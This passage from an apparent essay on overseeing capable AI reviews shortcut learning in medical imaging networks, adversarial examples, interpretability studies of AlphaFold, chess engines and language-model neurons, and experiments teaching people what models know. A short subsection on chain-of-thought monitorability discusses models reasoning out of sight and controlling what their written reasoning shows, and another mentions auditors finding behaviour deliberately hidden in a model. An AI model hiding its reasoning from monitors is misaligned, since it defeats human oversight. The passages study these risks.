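In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training.

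Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 90% of the positive cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative cases came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. A network could easily apply that rule, since a network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions.

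To check whether networks used the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues sampled the data so that only those rates changed, while the overall rate stayed at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two sources | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
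| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal pneumonia rates raised the networks' scores at the hospitals where they were trained and generally lowered them elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the gap between the two columns is large in every unbalanced sample. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the experimenters controlled the supposed cause directly.

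The networks identified the source partly from metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Removing the tokens would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

#### COVID-19 and the marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative images came from a single American hospital. The system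 lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the images. Saliency maps, which show the regions that contribute most to a prediction, often highlighted the left and right markers, printed arrows and the edges of the image. Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers also swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. The network's predictions shifted with the markers, and significantly more than they did when random patches of the same size were swapped. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image, where they appeared in many positive X-rays because of the patient's position, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

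The networks had also learned some real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and borders. They conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

#### Beer and the knee

Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, used knee X-rays from a national arthritis study to train networks on an implausible task, predicting whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The likely explanation is that X-ray equipment and practice varied by place and time, as did patients' diets. Healthcare in Europe quotes one of the researchers as saying that the network could even learn the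 year an X-ray was taken.

Here the implausibility of the task exposed the shortcut, but implausibility is an unreliable test, because reading a patient's sex from the retina had seemed implausible too. A knee might also reveal sex or body weight, which correlate with drinking habits. The network would then be detecting a real feature of the knee that isn't a sign of drinking beer.

Shortcuts are common in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the examples of surgeons' pen marks in photographs of skin, chest drains in X-rays, and the make of an MRI scanner.

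### Telling a sign from a shortcut

An overseer with only the pooled pneumonia data would have had no warning. The score of 0.931 came from a proper held-out test, but the shortcut also worked on the held-out patients. More human labour on the same data would not have helped, because a tree of people estimating the weight of every cue from these X-rays would have given the hospital's metal token a large weight, and the data would have supported them. Letting the overseer study the training data, as Christiano suggested, would in this case have led it to make the same error as the model.

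Telling a real sign from a shortcut requires cases in which the suspected cue changes but the disease does not, or the reverse. Data from another hospital may provide them, since its scanners, markers and disease rates differ.

But some shortcuts are the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the view of the X-ray in both of their datasets, so a COVID-19 model that exploited either might pass an external test. An even clearer example is the chest drain that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, which a network can learn to detect. Zech and colleagues observe that such a network may miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. Because every hospital uses drains, the network could still score well on X-rays from anywhere in the world.

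A fall in the score does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either. The retinal model did worse on diseased eyes, but a real sign can be harder to read in a damaged retina. A score may also fall because labels mean different things in different places. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, and the score still fell.

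#### Altered images

Editing an image tests the model directly, as the swapped markers did. The simplest edit is to mask, or hide, part of the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports that masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models. The same test found no sign of shortcuts in a model that detected glaucoma from retinal photographs, but this is weak reassurance because a model can still rely on the wrong feature within the right region.

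Image generators allow finer edits. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained one to reproduce medical images together with the features that affected a classifier, then varied one feature at a time. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examined the pictures. Some showed familiar signs, such as an enlarged heart. One showed that eye make-up pushed a classifier towards predicting low haemoglobin, presumably because women wear more make-up and tend to have lower haemoglobin. Others showed differences between male and female retinas that the panel could not find in the literature. The method produced all of these pictures in the same way, and the panel could sort them only by using outside knowledge. Lang and colleagues therefore treat the new retinal differences as hypotheses.

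More recent tools automate the search for shortcuts. When *RoentMod* (2026) added a disease to a normal chest X-ray, existing models often raised their estimates for other diseases too. The models may be relying on a shortcut, or the added disease may resemble the others.

*AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates a version of each X-ray with the patient's race changed and everything else held fixed, then tests statistically whether the diagnosis changes. On synthetic benchmarks, the test correctly flagged 96.1% of biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. At those rates, if one model in ten were biased, testing 1,000 models would flag 96 biased ones and 198 fair ones. The test also assumes that the generator can separate race from all the other factors in an image, and for chest X-rays nobody knows what that separation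 should look like. If the generator learned to associate bedside views with one racial group, it might change the view along with the race, and the auditor could not easily tell.

#### Causal knowledge

Editing an image shows that a model depends on a feature, but not whether it should. Darkening the area around the optic disc might make a model more likely to predict "male", either because men's retinas are darker or because some clinic photographed its male patients in dimmer light. To tell which, someone has to know how the feature got into the image.

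People often know enough to recognize a shortcut. They know that a virus does not move a metal token and that a drain is inserted after the diagnosis. The networks could not learn this from their training data, so human deliberation can help even where the model is far more accurate. But someone has to think to check for the shortcut. Zech and colleagues discovered only after training, by looking through the images by hand, that Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The network had separated the two departments without error.

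When no known mechanism explains a sign, the most useful knowledge is how the data were collected. Men and women mostly attend the same eye clinics and are photographed with the same cameras, so few shortcuts could reveal a patient's sex across many hospitals. The most likely explanation is therefore a real difference in the retina, though most of it has not been identified. Race is a harder case, because illness, access to care and the type of X-ray can all differ between groups. An overseer who cannot read the sign can still investigate these differences by asking who was imaged, where, on what machine and why. For a diagnosis, a screening trial can also track what happens to the patients.

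## Experiments on what the models have learned

The edited X-rays helped researchers catch networks that were relying on markers and borders. Researchers also edit inputs, or inspect a network's internal numbers, to learn what a skill consists of when nobody suspects a shortcut. An overseer can use the results only if someone can put them into words. For example, being told that the network looks ahead to its next move would help a person judge a chess program, but a complete list of the program's 109 million parameters would not.

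### Patterns in photographs that people do not perceive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly in order to fool a network. A photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog to a person, but the network labels it a cat. Researchers tended to treat this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the network is responding to patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, and that people do not perceive. Their main experiment went as follows:

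1. They trained an ordinary network on a standard set of labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a new class and altered the pixels very slightly, until the network assigned the photograph to that class.
3. They changed the label to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog now had the label "cat", so the whole set looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
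5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They picked the new classes either at random for each picture or by a fixed rule, such as always changing "dog" to "cat". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
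|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is a more convincing test than random labels. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and would then get ordinary dogs wrong, so any use of visible shapes would lower its score. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, when guessing would have given 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. With random labels, the alterations can leak a little information about visible shapes, and Gabriel Goh showed in a reply that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy.

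Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns as features. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to average zero. If the label *y* is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training measures only how well a feature predicts the label, so it rewards robust and non-robust features alike.

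The invented example of 1,600 weak cues shows how small changes can do so much damage. If someone shifts every cue by 0.05 standard deviations towards the other class, no single measurement looks odd. But the shifts add up and move the total by two standard deviations, so the best model's accuracy falls from 84% to 16%.

Different networks evidently learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues made a set of pictures with one network and trained networks of five other designs on them. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the pictures.

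#### Later challenges

Some adversarial examples are malfunctions. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that a new network could learn nothing useful from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary visual features, a network should be able to learn from them by other methods, including ones that do not use labels. The patterns worked poorly with those methods, so they look more like shortcuts specific to training on labels.

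*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) raises a third challenge. It proposes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people could say where such a pattern comes from, though they still could not see the change that triggers the feature.

If a tree of people had cleaned up the training pictures, they would have thrown out nearly all of them as mislabelled, yet those pictures and labels were enough to train a model to 87.9% accuracy on one test. Nobody can describe the patterns the model learned well enough for another person to apply them by eye. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

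### An energy function in AlphaFold

Nobody can write down how AlphaFold weighs all its evidence, but Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) offer a short hypothesis about what it learned. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, they argue that AlphaFold 2 contains an approximate energy function, which assigns a number to every possible shape of a protein. A protein normally settles into a shape with a low number. On this view, AlphaFold uses the correlated mutations in related proteins mainly to locate where to search, and uses the learned function to evaluate the shapes it finds.

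To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld the related sequences. They gave the network one protein's sequence and a candidate shape, which might be right or badly wrong, and scored the candidate by how confident the network was in its output and how little it had changed the shape. The scores ranked candidates by accuracy better than existing methods did. The network could therefore recognise a good shape without the related sequences it normally uses to find one.

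A biochemist who is told that AlphaFold has learned an energy function knows what kind of thing to expect. But the function itself is still in the network's weights, so they have to run the network to score a shape. A learned score might still serve an overseer better than Rosetta's handwritten formula, which did poorly in Zheng's contest, but the overseer would then be trusting one learned skill to check another.

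The network might also have produced this result by recognising shapes that resemble the natural proteins in its training data, without knowing about physical forces. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing cases in which the familiar answer is physically wrong.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested four newer systems, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how a protein and a small molecule such as a drug fit together. One test used CDK2, an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. All four systems still put ATP in the pocket. They then replaced the same amino acids with phenylalanine,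 which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The systems still tended to put ATP there, in some cases with atoms overlapping.

The glycine result is weaker evidence against these systems than it looks, because they place every molecule they receive somewhere, and a pocket lined with glycine still offers a few contacts along the protein's backbone. The overlapping atoms are stronger evidence, since even a crude energy function would rule them out. Laboratories have measured the structure of CDK2 hundreds of times, so the systems most likely recognised the protein and put ATP where it usually binds.

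The two studies tested different systems on different tasks, so they could both be right. A network may be good at recognizing which shapes suit a single natural chain but poor at recognizing what holds a drug in an altered pocket. But anyone who took "it has learned an energy function" literally would have expected ATP to leave the pocket. By contrast, a chemist who knows nothing about the network can still apply the lesson of the 2025 test, which is not to rely on such a prediction for a redesigned pocket.

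### Chess concepts and look-ahead

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it had no obvious reason to use the categories found in chess books. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether it did in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They trained probes, which are small models that read a network's internal numbers, or activations. The classifier that extracted race from a diagnostic network worked in a similar way. Each probe used a weighted sum of a limited number of activations to predict a human concept, such as king safety or whether a pawn has a clear run to the far end of the board. Traditional chess programs already had formulas for many of these concepts, so the researchers could compute the right answers automatically and probe each stage of the network at many points during training.

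The probes recovered many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the input board position, so the network computes something close to these concepts. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later, an order familiar to chess teachers.

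The match was incomplete, however, and McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. Such probes can also detect only concepts that researchers think to test for. Traditional programs had used many of the same concepts for years, and AlphaZero beat them, so its advantage must come from what the probes missed or from how the network combines the concepts they detected.

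*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes and several other ways of explaining networks can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A finding about a trained network therefore needs a comparison with an untrained one. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions.

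#### The follow-up move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) made that comparison and also tested causes in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero's network with its search program switched off. The network produces each move from a single pass over the position, yet it plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns on the board or by working out what happens next.

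The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for signs of the follow-up move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly changed board where the winning move worked less well. Then they copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If the network's choice changed, those activations had influenced it. At one layer, copying the square of the follow-up move reduced the winning move's chances, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the square of the immediate move and the square where the boards differed, no other square had nearly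 as large an effect.

The team also found a connection in the network that often passed information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the immediate move. The strength of this connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its type. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, a probe identified the square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the high accuracy depended on what Leela had learned.

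People can state this finding, and the idea is familiar. In difficult positions, Leela takes its follow-up into account before it moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks as far ahead as the player's fourth move, though the signal at that distance is weak. The network also considers alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares belonging to one promising line, it often switched to another. But the connections that mattered varied with the type of position, such as whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues say they do not have a good understanding of the exact algorithm.

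#### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Knowing that Leela looks ahead is not enough to predict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) devised a way to find the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

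The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

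A trainer who knew only that Leela looks ahead would expect it to play a checkmate it had found. If the trainer also knew that Leela's last layers are biased against sacrifices, they would predict its moves much better, and a club player could understand both facts. Even so, more than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles stayed unsolved after the adjustment, and the two facts don't explain how Leela judges a quiet position with no winning combination.

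### Readable neurons in language models

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each produce one number for every token. For years most researchers thought neurons were a poor place to look for meaning, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. An OpenAI project in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

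Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reversed this view in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that looked incoherent had developed from one idea. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes.

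*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested whether the descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. Another model, given only a description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That test is fairly easy, because it compares passages that activate the neuron with random text. A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its output with values guessed from the description. Where the neuron fired strongly, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore capture most of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, which is when it matters most, but they miss a substantial part.

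Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron helped a model produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, though it looks incoherent to someone who studies only the texts that make it fire. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

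Shone and Dunlap's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested practical uses of the readable neurons. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. This may matter more to an overseer than the detection scores, because an auditor looking for hidden behaviour has no labelled examples with which to train a classifier.

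If these results hold up, the mismatch between a language model's categories and human concepts is smaller than many people feared. But the results may not carry over to other kinds of models, because language models learn from text that people wrote. McGrath and colleagues had raised the same doubt about earlier findings of readable neurons, and studied AlphaZero partly because it had learned without human data.

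### From named parts to the whole computation

Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how a model produces an output. Anthropic (2025) describes its research in two stages. Its researchers first identify the interpretable building blocks, then describe the circuits through which the blocks interact to produce an output. Most of the recent claims about neurons concern the building blocks.

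Checking the circuits would take much longer. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons that their model selects in each layer for a token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If a model had 40 such layers, 12,800 neurons would matter for one token, and someone who spent a minute on each description could read them all in about 213 hours. But every layer can use the output of any earlier layer, so roughly 80 million pairs of neurons might affect each other. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need 25 years of nonstop work to check them for a single token. Most pairs will hardly interact, and software can discard them, but people would then be relying on the software to choose which pairs to ignore.

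Larger models make this harder. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous forum author inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, even though the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every neuron had a clear description, the explanation of a single token would be about twenty times as long for the largest model as for the smallest.

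A tree of assisted people could divide up the neurons and their connections. It is less certain whether they could combine their findings, because Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a late layer can overturn a result that every earlier part of the explanation supports.

#### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading those steps is far easier than tracing neurons, and if the computation really takes place in them, an overseer could follow it in ordinary language. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how training affects this. It measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains.

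Reasoning without writing improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that the model got better at predicting text during its first stage of training. Some changes to the network's design also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measurements imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence of the link with perplexity and urges every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

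The link complicates oversight because small models already beat people at next-token prediction, and as models improve at it, they can do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it as text. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps honestly, and the ability alone does not show that it is hiding anything. But a reader has less reason to assume that the model needed those steps to reach its answer.

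## Trials of teaching people what a model knows

People learn many skills from examples, with little explanation. A chess student works through puzzles on one theme, and a junior radiologist looks at thousands of scans beside someone who knows the answers. An overseer might learn a model's skill in the same way, even if people could not have reconstructed it and nobody can fully explain the network. The overseer could then judge the model's answers in new cases. Researchers have tried such lessons with chess grandmasters and ophthalmologists, and professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since 2016.

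### New chess ideas for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas that people did not already have and teach them to four of the world's best players. Researchers had previously probed AlphaZero for concepts from chess books. Schut and colleagues had no such list, so they used AlphaZero's preferences to define the concepts.

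The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the differences probably involved things AlphaZero had learned late in training. From each position, the researchers took the line that AlphaZero's search rated highest and several that it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations at every step.

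They then used an optimisation program to search for concept vectors. A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. As with the earlier probes, the weighted sum of the activations gives a single number. This number had to be higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to prevent something. They searched for the vectors that met this condition with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of the weights at zero. Each vector therefore represents something that AlphaZero's plan consistently increases or avoids.

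The researchers searched two late layers, where the network's representations of AlphaZero's games were more varied than its representations of grandmasters' games. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games. The board positions themselves were no more varied, so the difference arose inside the network. A 5% difference is only a hint that AlphaZero knows something people don't.

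#### Filtering the candidates

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether each concept could help another network learn. They collected prototypes, other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The network they taught was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the finished version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

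For comparison, the student also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned a concept faster from prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

Another filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from the main directions in human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

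Neither filter involved a person. The student network had the same design as its teacher, so a concept it learned easily might still be hard for a human. The novelty score compares games, so a plan could score as novel even if grandmasters know it but rarely get the chance to play it.

#### The lessons

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

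1. The player solved puzzles without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers did not name the concepts or tell the players which puzzles belonged together. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing.

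The table shows how many puzzles each player solved.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44% (7 of 16). Either way, that player solved only one more puzzle than before. Nearly half of the total gain came from the player who had solved none at first.

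The players gained an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Any set of whole-number changes that fits this pattern and adds up to 11 extra puzzles has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, so it is probably real but far from certain.

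#### What the players may have learned

The new puzzles in the last phase prevented players from remembering answers, but they may also have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, which makes the sets equally hard on average, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other.

The study also had no control group. A player who sees the obvious move fail in puzzle after puzzle will start looking for strange moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts. The researchers made a similar comparison with their student networks, but it would have been harder with people, because few play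 chess this well and those who took part had little time.

Players' moves were also scored against AlphaZero's choices. The researchers did not remove puzzles in which several moves were about equally good, and one grandmaster disputed one of AlphaZero's moves. The researchers did mark a player wrong for choosing the right move for the wrong reasons, which made lucky guesses less of a problem. Still, the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as good chess. If AlphaZero was wrong in some puzzle, a player who had learned to choose moves the way it does would make the same mistake and get credit for it. An overseer would need to catch that kind of mistake. A different strong engine could have checked many of the disputed answers.

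Scores did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. Harder puzzles or overthinking may explain some of these failures, and some ideas may need more than four examples. Schut and colleagues also think that players might have learned more with unlimited time, or with the chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replied.

Even the successes are hard to describe. On the concept that included the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they say it is not immediately clear what its examples have in common. In a tree of assisted people, someone who had learned such a concept could pass the puzzles on to others, but might not be able to write down a rule for solving them.

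### Signs of sex in the retina

The ophthalmologists in the retinal trial had a written description of what to look for. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the journal version of their study, Delavari and colleagues report how they taught people the five differences they had confirmed between men's and women's retinas.

The researchers drew their hypotheses partly from an image generator that altered retinal photographs to make a network more confident that the patient was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc. From these pictures and the maps of regions that influenced the network, the researchers identified 14 measurable differences to test. Nine passed the first round of testing and five passed the second.

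One of the rejected hypotheses shows why the researchers needed the larger test. Men's optic discs were larger than women's by 0.71 standard deviations in the 100 photographs, but by only 0.12 in the 400, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. If the researchers had started teaching after the smaller test, they would have taught doctors the difference as fact.

The trainees were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. They watched a short illustrated presentation on the signs, then practised on 50 pairs of photographs with feedback. The lesson took about 15 minutes. Before and after it, they took a test without feedback, in which they saw 100 pairs, each showing one man's retina and one woman's, and chose the man's.

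The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time before the lesson, no better than chance, and 65.9% afterwards. The non-experts went from 52.0% to 66.2%. Both groups scored higher during practice, at 74% and 80%, but their final scores are a better guide to what they could do unaided.

Delavari and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 2.63 for the ophthalmologists. This is the gain divided by the typical spread of scores within the group, which was only about five percentage points. The lesson's effect was therefore large relative to the differences between participants, but it did not make them good at the task. If they had to judge one photograph at a time, as in a clinic, with the same ability they would be right about 61% of the time.

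This trial also had no untrained group, but that matters less than in the chess study. People who start at chance and are never told which test answers were right have little to gain from taking the same kind of test twice. It is harder to tell whether participants learned from the description or from the 50 practice pairs, since feedback on those pairs could have taught them signs that nobody had described.

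#### Compared with the network

In a test with pairs, the percentage of correct choices estimates AUROC, so the trainees' 66% is directly comparable with the networks' AUROCs. Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public collection, and the best published network reached 0.97.

Delavari and colleagues point out that people did about as well as the network that had inspired the signs, which they see as consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had drawn from it. But people and the network could have reached similar scores using different signs. The five differences alone should give a score of about 61% to 65%, depending on how much the vessel measurements overlap. Those differences could account for most of what people learned, while the network used other signs that the researchers had missed. Comparing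 which photographs people and the network got wrong would help settle whether they relied on the same signs.

The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with work by Biederman and Shiffrar on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a job thought to require long practice. Novices who had learned one simple distinguishing feature did about as well as professionals. In such cases the hard part is finding the feature, so a model that helps people find it saves them most of the work.

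The same laboratory has since used a network to study diabetic eye disease. According to the University of British Columbia, the regions the network emphasised suggest that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the central retina, and men at higher risk of the more severe form, in which abnormal vessels grow. A clinical study could test this idea directly, so doctors would not need to learn the network's skill to use it.

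### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had far longer to learn, and good reason to try. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators, and players still discuss it.

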